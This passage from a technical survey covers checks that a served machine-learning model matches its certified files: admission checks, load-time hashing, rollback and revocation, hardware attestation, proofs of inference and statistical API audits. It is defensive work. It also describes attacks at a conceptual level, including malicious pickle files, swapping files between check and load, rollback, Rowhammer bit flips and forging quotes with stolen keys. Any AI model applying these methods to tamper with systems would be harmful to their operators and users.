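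Miao, Dai and Li (2026) show in *H-CRSPV* that a set of proofs about a merged model can be incomplete even if every proof is valid. In their example, a publisher merges a base model with two adapters before release. A full set of evidence has to show that the publisher added the numbers correctly, kept them within the permitted range, rounded them properly and put each adapter's numbers in the right place. A dishonest publisher could submit a valid proof of the addition but leave out the evidence about placement, and a host that checks only the proofs it receives would find nothing wrong.

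H-CRSPV prevents this by fixing the list of required statements before the publisher chooses any evidence. Several validators independently work out the list from a registered specification of the merge. Before checking any proofs, they reject the release if anything is missing or refers to the wrong object. The release becomes usable after a further period in which others can challenge it.

The researchers built 36 releases that each lacked something required. A check of only the submitted evidence accepted all 36, while H-CRSPV rejected all 36 and accepted six honest releases. Three simpler methods that also worked from a complete list did equally well. A single host probably doesn't need the network of validators, which is meant for organisations that don't trust one another and must agree on a decision. But the host should decide what evidence it requires before looking at what the publisher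 sent.

H-CRSPV still depends on a correct specification. If whoever registers the merge forgets to require a check on placement, the validators will not require it either. The prototype also covers only a restricted set of merges and doesn't deal with floating-point arithmetic in general.

### The same files under a newer library

The host can also change the model's behaviour by updating its software. Suppose a configuration file doesn't specify a temperature, and a new version of the library raises the default from 0.5 to 2. In the earlier example, the refusal rate would fall from 88% to 62%, though no file in the folder had changed. A new version may also round numbers differently.

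To prevent this, an attestation can include the digest of the *container*, a package that holds the serving software and everything it needs to run. Duddu and colleagues' enclaves do something similar during a test, because the enclave's identity covers the software libraries. But the attested score may no longer apply if the host then serves the model with different versions of those libraries.

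The container can also determine which model the host gets. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* explains that a file inside each of its containers specifies which version of the model to download. Someone who altered that file could make the host fetch an older version. If NVIDIA had signed that version too, the signature would be valid, so the host also needs to check that the version is the intended one. NVIDIA's example command requests the container labelled "latest", and that label can later point to different software.

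### How much should the digest cover?

Covering more files closes more of these gaps, but more harmless edits then invalidate the claim. If an attestation names only the root hash, correcting a typo in a signed README changes that hash, and the attestation no longer links the test results to the model.

A publisher may keep attestations in a file alongside the model. If the manifest covers that file, adding an attestation for a new test result means the signature on the whole model no longer matches, as ralphbean (2025) points out in *OMS model signature and other attestations*, a discussion on the signing project's GitHub page. In December 2025, ralphbean proposed leaving signature and attestation files out of the manifest by default. This seems safe, since each attestation has its own signature and the model doesn't need the file to run.

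Another option is to ignore harmless differences within a file. Before computing a wrapper's digest, Arif and colleagues' filter removes comments and reduces each run of spaces to a single space. They acknowledge that a strict rule will block harmless edits and a loose one may let through edits that matter. In Python, for example, a line's indentation can determine whether it runs always or only under some condition, so two versions of a Python wrapper that behave differently could have the same digest.

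It may be better for each claim to list the digests of the files it depends on. The equation that Dahlem and Vieira's adapters must satisfy involves only weights, so the host can edit the chat template without affecting the proof. A refusal rate also depends on the template, the tokenizer, the generation settings and the library, so the host would have to measure it again after the same edit.

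## The check at load time

Once a host can identify the files each claim depends on, it can test an artifact before letting it serve requests. This test, the *admission check*, combines manifests, signatures, attestations and proofs, and the order of the steps matters.

### The steps and their order

The host starts with its policy on claims and signers, which should also name the artifact it expects. The check then runs as follows:

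1. Fetch the files into an empty folder that no other program can change.
2. Compare the set of files with the manifest.
3. Compute each file's digest from its raw bytes, without parsing the file, and compare it with the manifest.
4. Check the signature on the manifest, and check that the policy allows this signer to sign this artifact.
5. Check that each required certificate or attestation names these digests and states the required property.
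6. If a certificate contains a proof, derive the statement to be proved from the received files and run the proof checker.
7. Build the model from the same bytes that passed the earlier steps.
8. Record the decision, and only then let the model serve requests.
9. If any step fails or cannot finish, refuse the artifact.

The private folder in step 1 matters because every later step depends on the files staying the same. Comparing the file names takes almost no time and can catch an added template or adapter before the host spends minutes hashing.

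Steps 3 and 4 are safe in either order, as long as both come before the host parses the model. Verifying a signature takes milliseconds, so a host that does it first can reject a forged manifest without hashing a large model. But a host that hashes files as they arrive has already done most of step 3 by the time the download ends.

Step 5 stops a publisher from supplying a genuine certificate for another model or for the wrong property. A proof doesn't have to include a digest if the host re-checks it, because step 6 ties it to the files.

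The host runs the proof checker after confirming that a signer it accepts has vouched for the files, because the checker can be slow and deriving the statement requires parsing the model. A host that accepts models from strangers based on a proof lacks that assurance, so it should accept only file formats that cannot run code.

The record should include the digests, the policy, the version of the proof checker and the result. If a laboratory later withdraws a test result, the host can then find every machine that admitted a model because of it.

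### Why hashing comes before deserialization

*Deserialization* means turning the bytes of a file back into objects in a program's memory. Many Python programs save models in a format called *pickle*, which stores instructions for rebuilding the objects. Those instructions can call functions, so a malicious pickle file can run an attacker's code while the host is loading it.

If the host loads the file before hashing it, code in the file may replace the hashing function or the expected digest before the check runs. The host might then report a match for a file it should have refused. Hashing the raw bytes first avoids this, because a hash function reads the file as data and doesn't run any code in it.

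*Modelstamp* (Dhekne, 2026) describes a small Python library built around this order. When a developer saves a model, the library writes a manifest next to it with the model's digest and the versions of the software in use. When someone loads the model, the library checks the manifest, the file's size and its digest before deserializing anything.

The library can also authenticate the manifest with an *HMAC*, a short value computed from the manifest and a secret key. The developer and the host share the key. Dhekne tried eight kinds of tampering:

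| What the attacker does | Result |
|---|---|
| changes the model but not the manifest | rejected |
| changes the digest in an unsigned manifest but not the model | rejected |
| replaces a signed model and manifest with an unsigned pair | rejected |
| replaces both and signs with a key the host does not trust | rejected |
| replaces a model and its unsigned manifest together | accepted |
| edits the model's description in an unsigned manifest | accepted |
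| replaces both and signs with the shared key | accepted |
| puts back an older pair with a valid signature | accepted |

Dhekne predicted all eight results from the design, so they show that the library works as intended but are little evidence of how many real attacks it would stop. The accepted cases show what a host has to add. A host that requires a signature would reject the replaced unsigned pair and the edited description. If the signature uses a public key instead of a shared secret, a host that can check a manifest cannot also forge one. The older pair is harder to reject because nothing about it is forged.

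Modelstamp also checks whether the same files are running under a newer version of a library. It tracks nine common Python packages and compares only those relevant to the model. For a model made with scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, these are scikit-learn and three packages it relies on. In 14 tests, Modelstamp reported the relevant changes and ignored the others, even when six unrelated packages changed at once.

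By default, a changed library version produces only a warning and the model still loads, which is reasonable when the change may well be harmless. But if the host's policy relies on a measured score that could depend on the library, the host should choose the stricter setting, which refuses to load the model. Under either setting, the comparison leaves out graphics drivers and most other system software.

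### The gap between check and use

Suppose the host opens digits.onnx, computes its digest and finds the expected value. It then gives the file's path to a loading library, which opens the file again. If another program replaces the file between these two steps, the library loads a model that the host has not checked, even though the hash function and the library both work correctly. Security engineers call this a *time-of-check to time-of-use* problem.

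*Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) proposes checking models on the graphics processor (GPU), partly to close the gap, but its sample code for PyTorch makes the same mistake. The code reads and hashes the file, then passes the file's path to PyTorch's loading function, which opens it again. Unless the caller supplies signers' keys, the sample also marks the model as verified without comparing its digest with anything. The published code is abridged, so the full program may do more, but a developer who copied the sample could end up with a check that accepts any file.

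The remedy is to read the file once and keep the bytes. Li, Ma and Yan (2026), in *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX*, built a loader that does this. Their system lets a company run a private adapter on someone else's cloud, inside a virtual machine that Intel's TDX protects. The loader works as follows:

- It compares the names of the files with the approved manifest.
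- It reads each file of the public base model into memory and checks the digest of those bytes.
- It builds the model's tensors from the same bytes, without opening the path again.
- It checks the digest of the finished weight tensor's data, in case something went wrong in the conversion.

The adapter arrives encrypted. Its owner releases the key only after checking what software the virtual machine is running, and the loader decrypts the adapter in memory without writing it to an ordinary file.

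Li and colleagues compared this loader with one that makes the same digest checks but then loads the model by path. They used a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, and replaced its weights file at different moments:

| When the researchers replaced the file | Loader that keeps the verified bytes | Loader that reopens the path |
|---|---|---|
| never | normal output | identical output in all 180 comparisons |
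| before the check | refused | refused |
| after the check | all 180 outputs unchanged | all 180 outputs changed |

The researchers replaced the file themselves at exactly the right moment, so the experiment shows what happens if an attacker replaces the file during the gap, but not how hard that would be. A few outputs would have shown almost as much as the 180 did, because the result depends on which file the loader reads.

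A host can close the same gap by preventing anyone from replacing the file. Li and colleagues also put the software and the model in a read-only disk image, which the machine measures as it starts. Before sending the machine secrets, anyone can compare that measurement with an approved value. With this image, the two loaders gave identical outputs in all 144 comparisons, and all 24 attempts to write to the model files failed. A host that uses such an image can safely load the model by path, but a host with a writable model folder needs to keep the verified bytes and load from those.

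The image has to be read-only for everyone who might attack it. A folder can be read-only for the model server and still be writable by another program on the same machine.

With the bytes kept in memory, the median loading time in this experiment was 6.2 seconds, compared with 5.6 seconds for loading by path, and the difference was within the variation between runs. But the base model's files came to only about 400 megabytes. A host that kept all the bytes of a 140-gigabyte model would need at least that much memory, unless it checked and handed over the file in pieces.

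A loader can also receive the right adapter and then fail to apply it. Li and colleagues therefore compared the model's outputs with the adapter switched on, switched off, and loaded at zero strength. Switching it on changed the output for all 144 requests, while the other two settings gave identical outputs. If the serving program set the adapter's strength, file digests alone would not reveal that it was running at zero.

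### Where the check belongs in a serving platform

Many companies serve models with Kubernetes, a system for running software across a group of machines. In *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, Kliukovkin (2026) studied where to put the check in KServe, a widely used platform for serving models on Kubernetes.

An operator submits a specification that gives the model's address. Kubernetes can apply security rules to the specification in a stage called *admission control*. If the specification passes, a program called the *storage initializer* downloads the model, and the model server loads it from a shared folder.

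Admission control cannot carry out the whole admission check because it finishes before the download starts. It could find the digest of the file stored at the address, but someone could replace that file before the storage initializer fetches it.

The answer is different if the publisher packages the model as a *container image*, the format in which Kubernetes receives ordinary software. The specification can then name the image by its digest, and the software that runs containers fetches that exact content. Kliukovkin compares four ways of delivering a model:

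| Delivery path | What fetches the model | Does the machine keep a copy? | Can admission control tie the specification to the bytes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| image run as a companion container | container software | yes | yes |
| image mounted as a read-only folder | container software | yes | yes |
| image downloaded by the storage initializer | storage initializer | no | no |
| separate files from cloud storage or a model hub | storage initializer | no | no |

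The two "yes" answers in the last column depend on the specification using a digest. Today's tools also need extra configuration to check images mounted as folders. For the other two paths, Kliukovkin concludes that the check belongs in the storage initializer, because it is the only part of the platform that handles every downloaded byte.

Kliukovkin proposed such a check to the KServe developers, who were still reviewing it in July 2026. An operator could specify an expected digest, a required signer or both. He also wrote the code for two of the delivery paths, so he has a stake in the comparison, but he has published his data and test programs.

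Sigstore's model validation operator already adds a signature check to Kubernetes. It only checks models for labelled groups of containers, so it skips any that someone forgot to label. It also runs separately from KServe's download code and cannot require a particular digest.

### Refusing when the check cannot finish

A check can pass, find a mismatch, or fail to give a result. A host *fails closed* if it loads the artifact only when the check passes.

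In Kliukovkin's design, the model server does not start if the signature file is missing, the checking program crashes, or the program cannot get the keys it needs. An attacker who controls the storage can delete a signature much more easily than forge one. If the host skipped the check when the signature was missing, deleting the file would be enough to get a malicious model admitted. If it also skipped the check after the other failures, an attacker could get the model admitted by crashing the checking program with a malformed file or cutting off its access to the keys.

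The drawback is that an attacker can then keep a model from starting by deleting one file. Kliukovkin accepts this, which is probably right for most services because an outage is visible and a malicious model may not be. Copies already running can keep serving requests while someone investigates. The host could also quarantine the artifact for human review, as Tan and colleagues' promotion gate does, provided the artifact serves no requests in the meantime.

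Ordinary faults will be more common than attacks. In Kliukovkin's tests, the storage initializer ran out of memory on the 140-gigabyte model until he quadrupled its limit. Li and colleagues found that their strictest policy rejected their own cloud machine because its platform software had an out-of-date status. They wrote a second policy that accepted this status but still checked other things, such as the hardware's signature and whether debugging was off. Such an exception weakens the guarantee, but much less than switching off the whole check would.

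Kliukovkin's design also has a warning mode, which reports a failed check but still starts the model. This mode gives no protection against an attacker, because the model can serve requests before anyone reads the warning. Before enforcing the check, a company can use this mode to find out which of its existing models would fail. Kliukovkin recommends setting a time limit on the warning mode and letting only the platform's administrators relax the policy, so that individual teams cannot quietly exempt themselves.

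### What the check costs

The cost depends heavily on when the host computes the digest. Kliukovkin measured this on one cloud machine, with files the size of typical models:

| Method | 14 GB | 140 GB |
|---|---|---|
| download only | 190.3 seconds | 2,220.4 seconds |
| hash while downloading | 190.4 seconds | 2,219.8 seconds |
| download, then hash | 203.6 seconds | 3,406.8 seconds |

Hashing during the download added less than 0.1%, because the processor could hash the data faster than it arrived. Hashing afterwards added 7% for the smaller file and 53.4%, or about 20 minutes, for the larger one. The machine had 32 gigabytes of memory, so much of the smaller file was probably still in memory when the hashing began, but the larger one had to be read from disk again. At the disk's limit of 125 mebibytes per second, reading its 140 gigabytes takes almost 18 minutes, so most of the delay comes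 from the slow disk and a faster one would reduce it.

The method that takes the least extra work is for the storage initializer to hash the bytes as they arrive and write them to disk. This misses any later change to the file, because the model server reads it from disk without checking it again. Kliukovkin's design makes the folder read-only for the server and relies on the other containers that share it not to change the files. If the server crashes and restarts, it reloads the files from that folder without another check.

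Keeping a copy of the model on the machine creates a similar conflict between starting quickly and checking the whole file. When Kliukovkin mounted the 140-gigabyte image from a stored copy, a new server was ready in 11.7 seconds, compared with 40.7 minutes when it downloaded the files from cloud storage. Hashing the stored copy before every start would increase the start time to about 20 minutes on his disk. Some operating systems avoid this wait by checking each block of a file as they read it.

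Hashing speeds vary widely between measurements. Modelstamp took 3.334 seconds to verify a 1-gibibyte file already in memory, or about 307 mebibytes per second. At that rate, a 140-gigabyte model would take about seven minutes. The large server in Meiklejohn and colleagues' tests was nearly a hundred times as fast. A host should measure the speed on its own hardware and software before deciding that checks are too slow.

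### Hashing on the graphics processor

Moving the check to the GPU, which has thousands of small processing units, can speed it up. An ordinary hash function works through a file in sequence, so it cannot use many of these units at once. In *Sentry*, Gan and Ghodsi (2025) instead use a Merkle tree, dividing the model into blocks of 8,192 bytes and hashing many of them in parallel. The largest model they tested, GPT2-XL, takes up 8.6 gigabytes, or about a million blocks.

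The tensors of a loaded model are scattered across the GPU's memory. Copying them into one continuous block would double the memory needed, so Sentry's fastest version hashes them where they are, using only 54 extra megabytes for GPT2-XL. On the main test machine, this version was 11 to 269 times as fast as hashing on the CPU.

The figure of 269 is for SHA3, a hash function that runs slowly on the ordinary processor. Many processors have special instructions that speed up SHA-256. For that function, the largest gain on the same machine was 30 times, and an A100, a data-centre GPU, reached 52 times. These smaller figures are the relevant ones for a host that already uses SHA-256.

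Sentry hashes the tensors in the memory where the GPU will use them, which avoids the gap between checking a file and opening it again. But the host has to parse the file first, and if the file is a malicious pickle, its code could run before Sentry hashes anything. Gan and Ghodsi assume that the machine running the check is secure, and that code could break the assumption. Sentry is therefore safer with a format that holds only numbers, or as a second check after the host has hashed the raw file.

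Sentry's digest also differs from an ordinary file digest, so the publisher has to compute and sign it separately. The published algorithms hash the numbers in each tensor but not its name or shape, so the host would have to check those another way.

Spoczynski and Melara propose a similar system, written for Intel GPUs but meant to work on other makers' hardware too. Their main objection to Sentry is that nothing protects the hashing from an attacker on the same machine. They want to run the hashing inside a protected environment that covers both the processor and the GPU, but this depends on Intel TDX Connect, a hardware feature they describe as still to come.

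They claim that their system cuts the time to verify a 100-gigabyte model from minutes to seconds. That is plausible if the model is already in main memory, since the 32-gigabyte-per-second connection they describe could move it to the GPU in about three seconds. They also claim that verification takes less than a millisecond per gigabyte, which can only apply to data already on the GPU, because moving a gigabyte there takes about 31 milliseconds. Sentry's speed gains were measured on named models and GPUs, so they are better evidence for now, although the largest model tested was under 10 gigabytes.

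Neither system would have helped much with Kliukovkin's 140-gigabyte download. His CPU already kept up with the incoming data, and a GPU cannot speed up a slow disk or network. GPU hashing is more useful when storage is very fast, or when a host rechecks a model already in GPU memory.

### Rollback to an older valid file

Suppose version 3 of the bank's digit classifier often misreads 7s from a new kind of scanner, and the publisher fixes this in version 4. An attacker who controls the storage can then carry out a *rollback attack* by putting version 3 back with its original manifest, signature and test results. Every digest matches and every signature is valid, so the host will accept the old version unless its policy rules it out.

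A proof does not help either. If version 3 came with a valid proof of robustness, the proof is still valid, because the network it describes has not changed.

The simplest defence is to put the expected digest in the host's policy, which then rejects every other version. The operator has to change the policy with each update and get the new digest from somewhere the attacker does not control. A policy that names only a signer is easier to maintain but accepts anything that signer has ever signed. Kliukovkin's design therefore also checks the model's name and, where available, its version. Without the name check, an attacker could substitute a different model from the same publisher.

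The host can also record the highest version number it has admitted and refuse anything lower. Dhekne lists such counters among the mechanisms that could prevent the replay that Modelstamp accepts. A newly started machine has no record of earlier versions, so the number has to be stored centrally. If version 4 turns out to be worse than version 3, the publisher could go back by releasing version 3's files again as version 5, with a new signature.

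The publisher could instead sign a daily statement that version 4 is current. An attacker could then replay an old statement for at most a day. But if the publisher's signing service were down for more than a day, a host that fails closed could not start new copies of the model.

### Revoking a certificate

Eastfield may also have to withdraw a claim about the newest version of a file, for example if it finds a bug in its accuracy test or someone steals its signing key. Withdrawing a certificate or attestation is called *revocation*. The signature on a revoked claim stays mathematically valid, so the host has to learn of the revocation from another source.

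Sigstore's short-lived certificates limit how long someone can use a key to sign, but the public log lets hosts keep accepting a signature made while the certificate was valid. So an attestation that should stop counting after six months needs its own expiry date, or the host's policy needs a maximum age.

For quicker revocation, the signer can publish a list of withdrawn claims. An attacker on the network may try to keep the host from receiving a new list, so the signer should sign and date each one, and the host should refuse to admit models if its copy is too old. If the maximum age is one hour, a short outage can stop new models from starting, but if it is a month, a withdrawn claim may remain in use for weeks.

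Proofs make it easier to recover from a bug in the proof checker. The host can install a corrected version and run it on the stored certificates, without waiting for each publisher to withdraw its claims. The host cannot do this if it has only a statement that a verifier reported success, because there is no proof to recheck.

Revocation must also cover models that are already running, because an admission check acts only when a model loads. The host can find these models in its records, but must then decide whether to stop them at once or let them finish their current requests. Li and colleagues leave this coordination and the replacement of old keys and software versions to future work. Kliukovkin lists protection against rollback as an open question for KServe, and Dhekne puts it outside Modelstamp's design.

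## Showing a remote user that the admitted model gives the answers

An admission check convinces only the host that runs it. The bank in the earlier example sends pictures of cheques over the network and gets digits back. If the hosting company says it checked the digit classifier before loading it, the bank has to take the company's word for it.

The company may have a reason to lie, because a smaller or quantized model costs less to run and customers still pay for the advertised one. Cai, Shi and colleagues point out in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) that a switch can also be fairly innocent, as when a busy service sends requests to a less busy version of the model. Even if the host loads the right weights, they can change in memory afterwards.

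A remote user can look for three kinds of evidence: a signed statement from a secure processor, a mathematical proof about a particular answer, or a statistical test of many answers.

### Hardware attestation of a running service

In Schnabl and colleagues' audits, a processor signed a statement, called a *quote*, about the software that ran a test. An operator (the company that runs the host) can also use a quote to show users what software is answering them. The quote contains the *measurement*, a digest of everything the protected machine starts with, including the operating system and its startup settings. The user's program checks the signature, then compares the measurement with the value anyone can compute from the published software. It then encrypts the user's request with a public key that the quote also covers, and the matching private key never leaves the machine.

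The key lets only the measured machine read the request. Without it, an operator could start one machine with the admitted model, show its genuine quote to every user, and answer from an ordinary server with a different model.

The overhead can be small. Cai, Shi and colleagues ran Llama-3-8B on an H100 graphics processor with and without protection. With 64 requests at once, protection reduced output by 2.9%, from 971 tokens per second to 943. With one request at a time, it reduced output by about 15%.

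But the measurement covers only what the machine contains when it starts. A server usually reads the weights from disk later, so the quote could be genuine even if the operator had put a different model on the disk.

### Checking the weights on every read

Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells access to models running in secure hardware, describes a solution in *How Tinfoil Proves Exactly What Model Is Running*. By its own account, its tool Modelwrap works as follows:

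1. Modelwrap downloads one exact version of a model from Hugging Face, checks the files against the hub's checksums, and packs them into a read-only disk image.
2. It divides the image into blocks of 4 kilobytes, hashes each block, and builds a Merkle tree with a 32-byte root.
3. Tinfoil puts the root in the startup settings of the machine's kernel. The measurement covers these settings, so a different root would produce a different measurement.
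4. Whenever the serving software reads from the disk, a Linux component called dm-verity hashes the block and checks it against the tree. If the block doesn't match, the read fails and the software never receives the data.

The quote therefore commits the machine to particular weights before it loads them. Each node of the tree combines 128 digests instead of two, so a 140-gigabyte model, with about 34 million blocks, needs only four levels of nodes above the blocks. The tree adds about 0.8% (1/128 + 1/128² + …) to the size of the image.

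Checking data as it is read also closes the gap between check and use. Tinfoil preferred this to verifying a signature on the files because whoever controls the physical machine could change the disk after the signature check. The TDX loader closes the same gap by keeping the verified bytes in memory.

Tinfoil reports that loading from a fast drive takes about 80% longer with these checks. Once the model is in the graphics processor's memory, it runs at full speed. Building the image took 5 seconds for a 549-megabyte model and more than 13 minutes for a 554-gigabyte one, but each version needs only one build. These are the company's own figures, though it has published the code.

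Anyone can rebuild a public model's image and confirm the root, but with a private model, outsiders can see only that the root stays the same between visits. The root differs from the file digest that a laboratory such as Eastfield would put in its attestation. To connect Eastfield's test result to the running model, someone has to build the image from the tested files, or Eastfield has to include the root in its attestation.

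### Weights that change in memory

dm-verity checks what the machine reads from disk, so it cannot detect a change to weights that are already in the graphics processor's memory. An attacker may be able to cause such a change with *Rowhammer*, a technique that accesses some rows of a memory chip so often that bits flip in neighbouring rows. *GPUHammer* (2025) presents the first Rowhammer attack on NVIDIA graphics processors with GDDR6 memory. The flipped bits reduced the accuracy of machine-learning models by up to 80%.

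One bit can matter this much because of how computers store numbers. In the common 16-bit format, flipping the highest exponent bit turns a weight of 0.5 into 32,768.

Such an attack changes neither the file on disk nor the signed quote. A host could periodically hash the weights in the graphics processor's memory, using a method like Gan and Ghodsi's. This would reveal a lasting change, but perhaps only after the damaged model had answered many requests. A proof for each answer could reveal the problem immediately, because the altered weights would no longer match the ones the proof requires.

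### Proving that an answer is correct

Ghodsi, Gu and Garg (2017), in *SafetyNets*, built what they believed was the first system for proving that an untrusted server had run a neural network correctly. It relies on the *sum-check protocol*, which lets a client verify a long sum without adding it up. Suppose that

g(x₁, x₂) = 1 + 2x₁ + x₂ + 3x₁x₂

and the server has to add up g over the four points where each variable is 0 or 1. The correct total is 1 + 2 + 3 + 7 = 13, but the server claims 14.

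1. The client asks for g(x₁, 0) + g(x₁, 1) as a formula in x₁. Its values at 0 and 1 have to add up to the claimed total. The true formula, 3 + 7x₁, gives 13, so the server sends 3 + 8x₁, which gives 14.
2. The client picks a random number, say 5. The server's formula gives 43, so the server now has to defend the claim that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) = 43. The true value is 38.
3. The server needs a formula in x₂ whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 43, and sends 11 + 21x₂.
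4. The client picks another random number, say 4, and the formula gives 95. The client calculates g(5, 4) itself, gets 75, and rejects the claim.

The client accepts a cheating server's false formula only if it happens to pick a number at which the false and true formulas agree. Two different straight lines cross at most once, and the client in SafetyNets picks from about 2⁶¹ numbers. For a whole network, the chance of accepting a wrong result was below 1 in 2³⁰, about one in a billion.

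The protocol suits neural networks because each layer mostly adds up products of weights and inputs. It works backwards from the output, replacing a claim about each layer with a claim about the layer before it. The last claim is about the input, which the client already has.

On small networks for recognising digits and speech, the proofs added less than 5% to the server's work. The client did 8 to 80 times less work than running the network itself would have taken. But the networks had to square numbers where most networks use a ReLU, and the client had to know all the weights.

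### Checking a random path

If a publisher commits to the weights in advance, the client no longer needs its own copy. Full cryptographic proofs can work this way, but they are slow for language models. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, found that one such system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to prove a single run of Llama-2-7B. They propose checking a small random part of the calculation instead:

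1. The server runs the model and records the value of every neuron.
2. It sends the client the answer and the root of a Merkle tree over these values, so it cannot change them later.
3. The client picks a random path through the network, from an output neuron back to the input, with one neuron in each layer.
4. For each neuron on the path, the server reveals its value, the values that feed into it and the weights that connect them. It also shows that the values and weights match the two commitments.
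5. The client recalculates each neuron on the path and rejects the answer if any value is wrong.

For Llama-2-7B, committing to the values took 5.8 milliseconds and checking the proof took 12.4. The proof is about 3.4 megabytes, compared with 183 kilobytes for zkLLM. The proof also reveals some of the weights, so the method suits public models better than secret ones.

The chance of catching a cheating server depends on how it cheats. If it runs a different model, its values tend to be wrong in many places. Anchuri and colleagues compared Llama-2-7B with its chat version, whose weights are very similar, and found measurable differences in every layer they tested. They also tried to forge values that would pass the check, but none came close to passing in about 3.5 million path checks.

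A server could instead run the right model and falsify a single neuron. In a layer of 4,096 neurons, a random path would have a 1 in 4,096 chance of hitting that neuron. If the server did this for 10,000 answers and the client checked one path for each, the client would have about a 91% chance of catching it at least once, but any particular false answer would almost certainly pass. Anchuri and colleagues say that protecting language models against every possible forgery is still an open problem.

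This weakness matters less if the operator wants to save money, because the server still has to run the expensive model to get the rest of the values right. It matters more if somebody wants to change one important answer, such as the amount on a particular cheque.

Anchuri and colleagues also describe a method for a client who can ask two servers and trusts that at least one is honest. If the answers differ, the client repeatedly halves the part of the calculation where the servers disagree, until that part is small enough to check. A calculation with a million steps would take about 20 rounds.

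### Tying a full proof to the request and the weights

A valid proof can be about the wrong request. In *VRMaaS*, Liao, Xi and colleagues (2026) studied this problem for *reward models*, which score other models' answers. In their example, a marketplace pays workers according to these scores, so a false score costs somebody money.

They tested an ordinary proof of this kind on two small networks. The proof remained valid when they changed the request it supposedly belonged to, the commitment to the model's weights, or any of four other details. Their own system has the auditor check these details together with the proof, and it rejected all the substitutions they tried.

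The provider ties the proof to the registered weights by showing that the values used in the proof match the public commitment. For a model with 8 billion parameters and an input of 512 tokens, this step took 155 of the 206 seconds needed for the whole process, while proving the calculation took 21. Across all the models tested, an auditor could check a finished proof in 1.9 to 5.1 seconds. The chance that the random algebraic checks miss a false calculation is below 1 in 2²²⁰, although the overall guarantee also depends on standard cryptographic assumptions.

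These times are acceptable for settling a payment later but not for a live conversation. The proof leaves out the tokenizer, so a provider could feed the model the wrong text and still produce a valid proof. The proof also covers a version of the model that calculates with whole numbers. When choosing the better of two answers, this version agreed with the ordinary model 93.5% to 99% of the time.

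### Testing which model an API serves

Many services offer neither quotes nor proofs, and users can then only examine the answers. Cai, Shi and colleagues tested several ways of doing this:

| Test | What they found |
|---|---|
| ask the model what it is | models often name their developer, but rarely give their size or precision correctly, and a hidden instruction can make them claim another name |
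| train a classifier on the text | about 50% accuracy at telling an original model from its quantized version, no better than guessing |
| run a benchmark | Llama-3-70B scored 78.2% on MMLU, and its 8-bit version scored 77.8% |
| compare the distribution of answers with the real model's | almost no power when the operator replaced only a fifth of the answers |

An operator can also recognise well-known benchmark questions and send only those to the real model. The probabilities a model assigns to its tokens reveal more about which model is running than its text does. But four of the 11 providers in a March 2025 survey did not disclose these probabilities, and the others disclosed only a few.

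*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) has since achieved much better results using only text. Honest operators choose different temperatures, add their own instructions, or discourage repetition, so a simple comparison can make them look dishonest. These choices tend to shift all the answers a little, whereas occasional use of another model produces a few very unusual answers, which the test looks for.

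The auditor sends 200 ordinary prompts and runs each answer through a local copy of the advertised model. For each token, the auditor computes the *surprisal* sₜ, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. If the model expects a surprisal of Hₜ, with variance σₜ², the answer's score is

z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²)

Suppose an answer has an expected total surprisal of 100 and the variances also add up to 100. If its actual total is 140, its score is z = (140 − 100)/√100 = 4. The auditor adjusts the temperature until the scores of all 200 answers add up to roughly zero, then counts the answers that score above 3. Too many of them (more than seven, in one of the four setups) suggests that another model wrote some of the answers.

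Mei and colleagues tried this on two open models. When another model wrote 10% of the answers, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 cases. It wrongly flagged each of 26 ordinary honest services at most 6.9% of the time. An audit cost less than 16 cents in fees and took up to eight minutes on a graphics processor.

The test did worst when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served by its own developer. On long answers, it caught this substitution at most 7% of the time. The test is also a poor way to detect quantization, because its list of legitimate setups includes some quantized models. That is reasonable for an audit of honest billing, but a bank relying on a proof about the original weights would want to know if the model had been quantized. A positive result doesn't prove fraud either, since the test usually flagged one service that openly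 adds its own instructions.

### What a dishonest operator could still do

The main problem with hardware attestation is that the operator may have physical access to the hardware. In October 2025, researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech disclosed an attack called TEE.fail. According to SecurityWeek, they placed a device between a computer's processor and its memory, and used the data it captured to extract secret keys from Intel and AMD systems, including the keys that sign quotes. An operator with those keys could forge a quote. The attack also defeats NVIDIA's attestation for graphics processors, because that attestation depends on a protected virtual machine on the main processor.

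Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes the attack as cheap and simple, and says it takes about three minutes. The attacker also needs control of the operating system's kernel, which the machine's owner can easily get. Unmitigated Risk, a security blog, says the device costs about $1,000. SC Media reports that neither Intel nor AMD plans to issue mitigations. An operator that rents machines from a large cloud company would probably need help from someone inside the data centre to carry out the attack, so users should ask who owns the machines.

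Other attacks need only software. Unmitigated Risk lists CacheWarp, a 2023 attack on AMD's protected virtual machines. It also lists a flaw found in 2025 that let attackers load altered microcode, the processor's internal instructions. Manufacturers can fix some of these flaws with updates, and users can reject quotes from processors that lack the updates. Even then, the manufacturer remains part of the trusted base.

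An operator with a stolen signing key could do everything in the following table and still pass attestation. The other methods do not depend on the hardware maker, but they differ in what they catch:

| What the operator does | Full proof of each answer | Random path for each answer | Statistical test of 200 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| uses a very different model for every request | caught | very likely caught | very likely caught |
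| sends 10% of requests to a closely related model | caught on those requests | probably caught on those requests | often caught, but some substitutes almost never |
| uses a quantized version | caught, unless the proof is about that version | depends on how much rounding error the client allows | often missed |
| changes one word in one answer | caught | probably missed | missed |

For a small model such as the digit classifier, the bank could reasonably ask for full proofs. For a live chatbot, hardware attestation is more practical, and users can add a statistical test from time to time. An operator who forges attestation quotes to hide a cheaper model would still have to produce answers that look like the advertised model's to pass the test, which does not depend on any key the operator could steal.

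## When the right file computes something other than the certified function

Suppose an honest hosting company loads the exact digit classifier that the developer certified, and a genuine quote shows the bank which software is running. The network can still return scores that the proof does not allow for, as Murray's tampered classifier did through rounding alone. The machine may also add numbers in a different order from run to run, which changes the rounding.

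### Rounding and the order of a sum

Computers usually store numbers in *floating point*, as a fixed number of binary digits multiplied by a power of two. Double precision is a floating-point format that uses 64 bits. From 2⁵³ (about nine quadrillion) upward, its numbers are at least 2 apart, so it can store 2⁵³ and 2⁵³ + 2 but not 2⁵³ + 1.

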